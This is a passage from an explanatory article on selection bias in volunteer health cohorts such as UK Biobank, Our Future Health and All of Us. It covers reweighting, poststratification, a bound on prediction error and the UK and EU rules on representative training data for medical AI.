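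Reweighting cannot make up for missing people who have no counterpart in the cohort. UK Biobank invited nobody over 69, and giving a 69-year-old a weight of 50 does not show what happens to an 80-year-old. The same is true of any other group that had practically no chance of joining.

Weighting also loses precision within the very groups it is supposed to help. In the earlier example, all 100 tenants had a weight of 5.5. Suppose the developers add health to the weighting model, and 95 tenants in good health now have a weight of 4 while the other 5, in poor health, have a weight of 34. Tenants still count as 550 people in total, but their effective sample size is:

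550² / (95 × 4² + 5 × 34²) = 302,500 / 7,300 ≈ 41

A single diagnosis among the five would raise the tenants' estimated risk by about 6 percentage points. Weights that more closely reflect who is missing can make an estimate depend more on a few people.

The published weights are even less useful for ethnic minorities. Schoeler and colleagues excluded the 28,371 participants who did not describe themselves as White, so their weights can be used only for White participants. The census weights cover all ethnic groups but put Bangladeshi, Indian and Chinese participants in one Asian category, so they can increase the influence of Asian participants overall without correcting the shortage of Bangladeshi participants.

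Both sets of weights also account only for who joined UK Biobank, not for who later came back for a scan or wore an activity monitor. A developer who trains a model on heart scans would need another set of weights to account for who came back. These should be easier to build, because UK Biobank has first-visit data on the participants who did not return.

### Weights in a prediction model

Most of this research concerns associations. Few studies weight a volunteer cohort, build a risk model from it and report how well the model works in minority groups, and there seem to be none for UK Biobank. The closest example is *Representative Pure Risk Estimation by Using Data from Epidemiologic Studies* (2022), in which Wang, Li and colleagues used a cohort of 567,169 members of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, to predict death within ten years. Their predictors were age, sex, race or ethnicity,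 smoking, physical activity, body mass index and self-reported health.

The researchers first weighted the cohort to resemble 9,306 people of the same age in a national health survey. After weighting, the cohort looked much like the population, and the average predicted risk was about right in most groups. But the model still predicted too few deaths among Black people and far too many in the "other" group, who were mostly Asian American. The weighted cohort matched the survey on the recorded characteristics, but people with the same characteristics died at different rates in the two samples.

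Wang and colleagues therefore added a second step, poststratification, which uses national death rates. Suppose the weighted cohort implies 500 deaths among 10,000 Black men in their sixties, but official records show 700. They multiply the weights of the men who died by 1.4 (700 / 500) and those of the survivors by 0.98 (9,300 / 9,500). They do the same for every combination of age, sex and race, and then refit the model.

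| Hazard ratio for death, compared with White people | Raw cohort | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Other, mostly Asian American | 1.01 | 0.65 |

The difference in risk of death between Black and White people was barely visible in the unweighted cohort. Shifting only the intercept could not have restored it.

After both steps, predicted and actual deaths agreed closely in every group. Wang and colleagues checked the predictions against the same official death rates they had used in the adjustment, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. It also does not show that the model is accurate for, say, poor Black men, because those death rates were not broken down by income. The survey alone would not have been a good alternative, because it included only 282 deaths among Black people and 40 in the "other" group.

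In their simulations, when people's chance of joining depended on the disease and the weighting model left the disease out, weighting did not reduce the bias in the affected hazard ratio and made the estimate less precise. The second step, adding the disease rates for each group, removed much of the bias.

A developer using UK Biobank could try something similar with national death or cancer rates broken down by age, sex and area deprivation. That would correct, at least on average, for deprived volunteers being healthier than their neighbours. The method would be much harder to apply to diseases without a reliable national register, because the official rates would miss undiagnosed cases too.

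### A limit on how bad it could be

Weighting gives one estimate of how a model would perform in the target population, and that estimate is wrong if the weights leave out something important. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) instead calculate a limit that the model's average error should not exceed. They measure error as a loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction gets further from what happened. With the log loss, a predicted risk of 12% gives a loss of 2.12 if the patient falls ill and 0.13 if not.

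Their inequality is:

R ≤ average over the cohort of (w × φ × loss)

R is the model's average loss in the target population, which can't be measured directly. The weight w is the usual correction for characteristics, such as age and education, that affected who joined and whose distribution in the population is known.

The new term, φ, deals with characteristics that also affected who joined but whose full distribution in the population is unknown. Suppose health is one of these. For each participant, φ is a ratio based on how common their combination of predictors and outcome is among people of the same age and education. The numerator is the highest frequency in any health group, and the denominator is the frequency among all matching participants. In effect, the method assumes that the population could consist of whichever group makes each kind of error most common.

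Suppose a simple model gives everyone in a cohort a risk of 12%, which is correct on average. Suppose also that the cohort already matches the population on the known characteristics, so the weight w is 1 for everyone.

| | Fall ill | Stay well |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 12% | 88% |
| Participants in good health | 10% | 90% |
| Participants in poor health | 30% | 70% |
| φ | 30 / 12 = 2.5 | 90 / 88 = 1.02 |
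| Loss | 2.12 | 0.13 |

The average loss in the cohort is 0.37, and the bound is 0.75. If half of the population were in poor health, the true loss would be 0.53, and if everyone were, it would be 0.73. The bound is slightly higher because it combines the worst case for people who fall ill with the worst case for people who stay well, although no single population could be the worst for both.

The inequality holds if three conditions are met. The loss must never be negative. Among people who are alike on everything that affected participation, joining the cohort must be unrelated to the predictors and the outcome. Every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of joining.

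Developers need less information about the population than they would for full weighting. They need to know the distribution of at least one characteristic that affected who joined, and the average and spread of the other characteristics that might have affected it. They need no outcome data from the target population. A search procedure then looks for the characteristics that the weights must include to make the cohort's averages match the population's.

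This relaxation is useful because summary figures are much easier to get than individual records. But the cohort must still have measured everything that affected participation. If cautious people were more likely to join and nobody measured caution, the bound can fail, just as ordinary weights can. The bound also can't cover 80-year-olds in UK Biobank.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on 255,612 people from All of Us, the American cohort. They treated these people as the whole population and trained models on skewed samples of them, so they could compare each bound with the true loss. They chose prediction tasks in which the models did noticeably worse in the full population.

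| | Artificial data | All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| True loss at or below the new bound (within a small tolerance) | 90% | 97% |
| True loss at or below the best alternative estimate | 50% | 82% |
| Average amount by which the bound exceeded the true loss | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The alternatives, including ordinary weighting, estimate the loss itself rather than an upper limit, so they should be too low about half the time. The more useful result is that the bound was usually not far above the true loss. In All of Us, it exceeded the true loss by more than 0.17 in only about 5% of cases. For comparison, the loss in the example above rises by 0.16 when the share of people in poor health reaches one half.

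The bound failed in 3% or 10% of tests, so it is not a guarantee. It tended to fail when the sample was so small or so heavily skewed that some kinds of people were missing from it. The weights also varied widely. In All of Us, this variation was enough to reduce the effective sample size to about a twenty-sixth of the original, which would leave a cohort of 10,000 with the information of fewer than 400 people.

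The researchers also tried the method on a naturally skewed dataset, MIMIC-IV, which contains the records of more than 200,000 patients from one American hospital, with All of Us as the target population. For models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, they could calculate the true loss in All of Us. The bound came close to it, while the other methods did much worse. For deaths in hospital, the method predicted that the model would do worse in All of Us, which fits earlier research on single hospitals, but nobody could check the figure because All of Us did not have the necessary data.

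All of Us deliberately recruits neglected groups, but its participants are volunteers, so Liu and colleagues overstate its reach when they describe it as nationally representative. The MIMIC-IV test therefore shows that the method can predict a model's performance in another skewed dataset, but it is weaker evidence about the American population.

So far the method works best with a small number of categorical variables, such as whether someone smokes, so it suits a short risk score much better than a neural network that processes heart scans. It also gives a single bound on the average loss for the whole population, and Liu and colleagues leave bounds for particular groups to future work. If tenants made up a tenth of a population, a model with an average loss of 0.30 among owners and 0.80 among tenants would average 0.35 overall, within a bound of 0.40.

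## Newer cohorts, outside testing and the rules for developers

Recruiting more tenants works better than giving extra weight to the few who joined. In the earlier example, weighting 900 home owners and 100 tenants left an effective sample size of 308. If the cohort had recruited 500 of each, it would need weights of 0.9 and 1.1, and the effective sample size would be 990. Newer cohorts have tried to recruit this way, with mixed results.

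### Our Future Health

Our Future Health, the British cohort that hopes to reach 5 million adults, began recruiting in October 2022. Before opening a clinic, it writes to people or households within about five miles. Anyone aged 18 or over can also sign up online without an invitation. Participants answer a questionnaire of about 35 minutes and book a 15-minute appointment for measurements and a blood sample. UK Biobank asked much more of its volunteers. According to *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, recruitment started in relatively deprived areas and gave priority to ethnic groups that research had neglected.

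Even so, the most deprived fifth of areas supplied 13% of participants and the least deprived fifth 27%. All but one minority ethnic group was under-represented. Cook, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Profile*, show how the mix changes as people go through the stages of joining (the figures are from June 2025):

| | Agreed to join | Answered questionnaire | Also gave a usable blood sample | UK adults |
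|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 13.1% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 20% |
| Least deprived fifth | 26.5% | 27.9% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Asian | not known | 5.4% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Black | not known | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Aged 18–29 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Aged 80 or over | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

Of the people who agreed to join, about 48% in the most deprived fifth had completed both steps, compared with 63% in the least deprived fifth. Some of the others may still finish. For now, a developer who needs blood samples has a more affluent group than one would expect from the headline figure of 13%. Nobody can calculate the same loss by ethnicity, because people give their ethnicity only once they start the questionnaire.

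Among people who completed both steps in Our Future Health, the least deprived fifth outnumbers the most deprived by 2.7 to 1. In UK Biobank, people invited from the least deprived areas were also 2.7 times as likely to take part as those from the most deprived. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cohorts use different deprivation indices and Our Future Health did not invite every area equally. But if Our Future Health sent more letters to deprived areas, the gap in willingness to join must be larger than 2.7 to 1. Shorter appointments and local clinics don't seem to have closed it.

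The improvement in ethnic mix is small too. About 10% of Our Future Health participants who answered the questionnaire were not White, compared with 14.9% of UK adults, so their share was about two thirds of what it would be in a representative sample. The equivalent figure for UK Biobank was 62%, based on the national population at the time. Nearly all of Our Future Health's participants live in England, which is more ethnically diverse than the rest of the UK, so the shortfall would be larger in a comparison with England alone.

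Because of its size, the cohort still has 154,124 full participants from the most deprived fifth and 20,667 who are Black, compared with about 8,000 Black participants in UK Biobank. It also has 38,400 full participants aged 80 or over, an age group that UK Biobank did not recruit.

Researchers will have to follow these people for years before they can use their data to test a model that predicts future disease. At UK Biobank's average rate, 20,667 people would have about 31 dementia diagnoses within five years of joining and about 470 after 16 years. By the earlier calculation, a reasonably precise AUC needs about 110 cases. Our Future Health's participants have a wider range of ages, so the true numbers will differ, but a good test of a dementia model among Black participants is probably a decade away.

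### Volunteers who are not uniformly healthy

Our Future Health's volunteers are healthier than the general population by some measures and less healthy by others. Among men, 7.4% smoke, compared with 13.2% in the Health Survey for England. Lung cancer is also less common than in the country as a whole, whether measured by participants' own reports, hospital records or the cancer registry. But 43% of participants report a long-standing illness, compared with 40% in the survey, and depression and anxiety are more common than in national estimates.

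*Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* suggests several reasons, including the pandemic and changes in how readily people report mental illness. Long NHS waiting times may also have attracted people who wanted a health check they couldn't get elsewhere. If new cases follow the same pattern, a model trained on this cohort would predict too little lung cancer and too much depression. A developer would need to check the figures for each disease against national rates, as with cancers in UK Biobank.

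The participants are also highly educated. Around 52% have a degree, while about a third of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales had a degree or similar qualification at the 2021 census.

Labels are a further problem, because the cohort does not yet have general practice records. The researchers compared participants' own reports with hospital records using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

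κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 for cancer but only 0.29 for high cholesterol. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 people report high cholesterol, 80 have it in their hospital records, and 60 are in both groups. The two sources agree about 84% of people, but chance alone would produce agreement of 75.2%, so kappa is about 0.35. In the data used to train a model on these hospital records, 140 of the 200 people who reported high cholesterol would be labelled as not having it.

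Because the cohort is large and invites households, it should include many pairs of siblings, and of parents and children. These pairs could help researchers study volunteering itself. Siblings share some stretches of DNA and differ in others. If a gene variant makes people more likely to volunteer, it should be more common in the stretches that two participating siblings share than in those they don't. Researchers can therefore look for genetic influences on joining without data on the people who refused, and then check whether weights based on education or health remove those influences.

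### All of Us

The American cohort All of Us made enrolling under-represented groups a central aim. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) describes 245,388 people with sequenced genomes. About 46% were from racial and ethnic minorities, and 77% belonged to at least one group that research has historically under-represented. The second figure is high partly because the programme's definition also includes older people, rural residents and people on low incomes.

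Recruitment on this scale gives developers enough people to compare groups, which UK Biobank often does not, but it does not make the recruits typical of their groups. Many people join All of Us through a hospital or clinic, so they may be less healthy than their neighbours, whereas UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier than theirs. Type 2 diabetes is more common in All of Us than in the British and Finnish cohorts. Most of that difference probably reflects differences between the two continents' populations, but the way people join could add to it.

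All of Us is most useful as an outside test for a model built on UK Biobank data, because the two cohorts are probably biased in different directions.

### When cohorts agree

Researchers often take agreement between cohorts as a sign that a finding is sound. The Our Future Health paper compared 18 well-known associations, such as the one between smoking and respiratory disease, with the same associations in UK Biobank. The correlation between the two sets of odds ratios was 0.78.

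Agreement between the two cohorts rules out some errors, such as a fault in one cohort's questionnaire that would be unlikely to appear in the other, but it can't rule out a bias that both share. Suppose inactive people die at twice the rate of active people, but inactive people who are already ill rarely volunteer. Both cohorts might then give a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2, so their results would match but be wrong. The correlation could also be high even if every association were much weaker in one cohort than in the other.

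Agreement between datasets is better evidence when people entered them in different ways. *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes ALADYNOULLI, a model of 348 diseases. Its developers applied it to 427,239 people in UK Biobank, 208,263 in All of Us and 48,069 patients of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group.

The model identifies "signatures", sets of diseases that tend to occur in the same people. It represents each person as a mixture of signatures and calculates their risk of a disease as a weighted average of its probability under each signature. If someone's mixture is 70% cardiovascular and 30% inflammatory, and a disease has a yearly probability of 2% under the first signature and 0.5% under the second, their yearly risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 1.55%. The full model also uses age and polygenic scores,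 and updates the risk over time.

The developers found 21 signatures, and a typical one kept about 80% of its composition from one cohort to another. British volunteers and Boston hospital patients differ in many ways, so this is fairly strong evidence that these diseases really cluster. It is much weaker evidence of how often they occur. Heart attacks and strokes could cluster in every cohort, and the risks estimated from those cohorts could still be wrong for poor patients.

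In predicting breast cancer within one year, ALADYNOULLI had an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, an older risk score. But 0.549 is barely better than guessing, so the Gail model was easy to beat. Over such a short period, the records may also contain signs of a cancer that doctors were already investigating. None of these datasets includes people who stayed away from both research and hospitals.

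### Records of people who never volunteered

Health records, such as those behind QRISK3 and Delphi-2M's Danish test, come much closer than UK Biobank to covering everyone, including the sort of people who didn't respond to its invitation, but they contain far fewer measurements. Hardly any patients have had a research scan or a test of thousands of blood proteins. Even blood pressure is missing for many healthy young adults, because nobody had a reason to measure it. People who aren't registered with a doctor are absent, and people who rarely see one have sparse records.

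The two kinds of data can be combined. Suppose a cohort shows that people with a high level of some protein have twice the risk of everyone else, and that a fifth of people have a high level. The average ten-year risk is 5.6% among the volunteers but 8.4% in the health records of the target population. If r is the risk for people without a high level:

0.8 × r + 0.2 × 2r = 1.2r

| | Average risk | Risk without high protein | Risk with high protein |
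|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort alone | 5.6% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Cohort's ratio, records' average | 8.4% | 7.0% | 14.0% |

With a treatment threshold of 10%, a doctor using the cohort alone would treat nobody, while a doctor using the combined estimate would treat everyone with a high level of the protein. The method assumes that high levels are as common among non-volunteers as among volunteers, which may be false if the protein is a sign of poor health. If a third of the target population had a high level, the two risks would be 6.3% and 12.6%. A developer could find out how common high levels are by measuring the protein in a few hundred ordinary patients.

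Using everyone's records is politically contentious because, unlike UK Biobank's participants, the people in them did not volunteer for research. In 2025, NHS England paused Foresight, a model trained on the records of about 57 million people, after doctors' organisations objected that nobody had consulted them about this use of general practice data.

### What the guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main checklist for articles about clinical prediction models and has 27 items. It asks developers to describe known health inequalities between groups and any steps they took to make the model fair. It also asks whether they assessed the outcome in the same way in every group, which is directly relevant to missed diagnoses. Developers are expected to report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", and to discuss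 a non-representative sample as a limitation of the study.

TRIPOD+AI governs what an article reports. A developer could comply in full by reporting that a model works badly for Black patients.

STANDING Together, an international project that published its final recommendations in 2024, focuses more on the data. Its 29 recommendations cover both assembling health datasets and using them. Those who assemble one should document who is in the data, who is missing and why. Developers should identify the groups that a model might serve badly, compare its performance in those groups, and explain what the dataset cannot show. For a model trained on UK Biobank, this would mean discussing the low response rate as well as the number of participants.

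Neither document is legally binding, though a journal can make TRIPOD+AI a condition of publication. The principles of good machine learning practice that British, American and Canadian regulators issued in 2021 are not binding either. One of them is that data should be "representative of the intended patient population". NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, asks companies, in its evidence framework for digital products, to consider health inequalities and ways to reduce bias. The framework is voluntary, although an NHS buyer may ask to see the evidence.

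### What the law requires

The most specific legal provision is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. It requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as far as possible complete and free of errors, for the system's intended purpose. The data's statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

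This requirement will be binding on most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body before sale in the EU, including those from British companies. The 2024 text set a start date of August 2027 for these devices, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to August 2028.

The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently representative". Whether a cohort that is 94.6% White meets the standard would depend on the intended purpose, so a regulator could reasonably accept it for one model and reject it for another. A ten-predictor heart score that the developer has recalibrated in each ethnic group is easier to justify than a heart-scan network whose training data included 15 Black participants. A developer could also meet the standard superficially, by matching the population's shares of age, sex and ethnicity with volunteers who are healthier than other people in their groups.

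In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding and require devices to be safe and to perform as intended, but they have no equivalent of Article 10. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, many AI products also get no outside check because manufacturers themselves declare them Class I, the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits.

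The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the commission behind those findings. The commission reported in September 2026 and wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. Research for the commission included workshops with 78 members of the public, and one principle that emerged was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also recommends stronger enforcement powers and continuous monitoring of products after they enter use.

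Monitoring could reveal failures that tests on volunteers miss, because it would cover the patients who come for care. But it would need to break results down by group, and it would take a long time to find errors in a ten-year risk score. If it checked predictions against diagnoses, it would also miss undiagnosed cases.

The government accepted all 44 of the commission's proposals in October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but acceptance does not by itself change the law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may update AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify these devices. The consultation could matter more for risk scores because it may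 determine which of them need an outside check.

The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that studies ethnic inequalities in health, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* in September 2026, after a discussion with health organisations in July. The Observatory calls for early involvement of patients from diverse communities (NHS Race and Health Observatory, 2026, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*). It also wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI, though it has no power to impose them (Bone, 2026, *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*).

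NHS organisations have a binding duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages, among other protected characteristics, but these do not include deprivation. A health minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the health department had made no central equality assessment of the growing use of AI in the NHS (Ahmed, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Individual trusts decide which tools to adopt and are expected to make sure they are equitable. This seems a poor division of labour, because few trusts have enough patients from each ethnic group to test a model of a rare disease by themselves.

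Hospitals can also make voluntary standards binding by writing them into contracts. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) gives hospital leaders sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a product before buying it, at a time when US federal requirements are being narrowed. A hospital that refuses to buy a product without results by ethnicity and deprivation could get them sooner than a regulator would. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for them.

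### What developers actually report

Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 articles against the original TRIPOD reporting checklist. The typical article reported only 39% of the required items.

Studies of medical AI report deprivation less often than age, sex, or race and ethnicity. In *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records*, Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) examined 164 studies. About 79% reported patients' ages and 76% their sex, but only 36% reported race or ethnicity and 8% any measure of socioeconomic status. Only 12% of the models had been tested on an outside population.

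Public documents about products on sale contain even less. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries for 692 devices that the US regulator had cleared by 2023. About 25 summaries (3.6%) reported race or ethnicity, and about six (0.9%) included socioeconomic data. Companies may have given the regulator more information, but a hospital choosing a product would not see it.

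All three reviews cover work from before TRIPOD+AI, so they don't show whether the new checklist has helped. The dementia score ITU-DESC was published two years after the checklist, still without results by ethnicity or deprivation. Many hospitals don't record patients' incomes, which is a fair reason for leaving out such results, but UK Biobank has data on both area deprivation and household income, so missing data are a weak excuse there.
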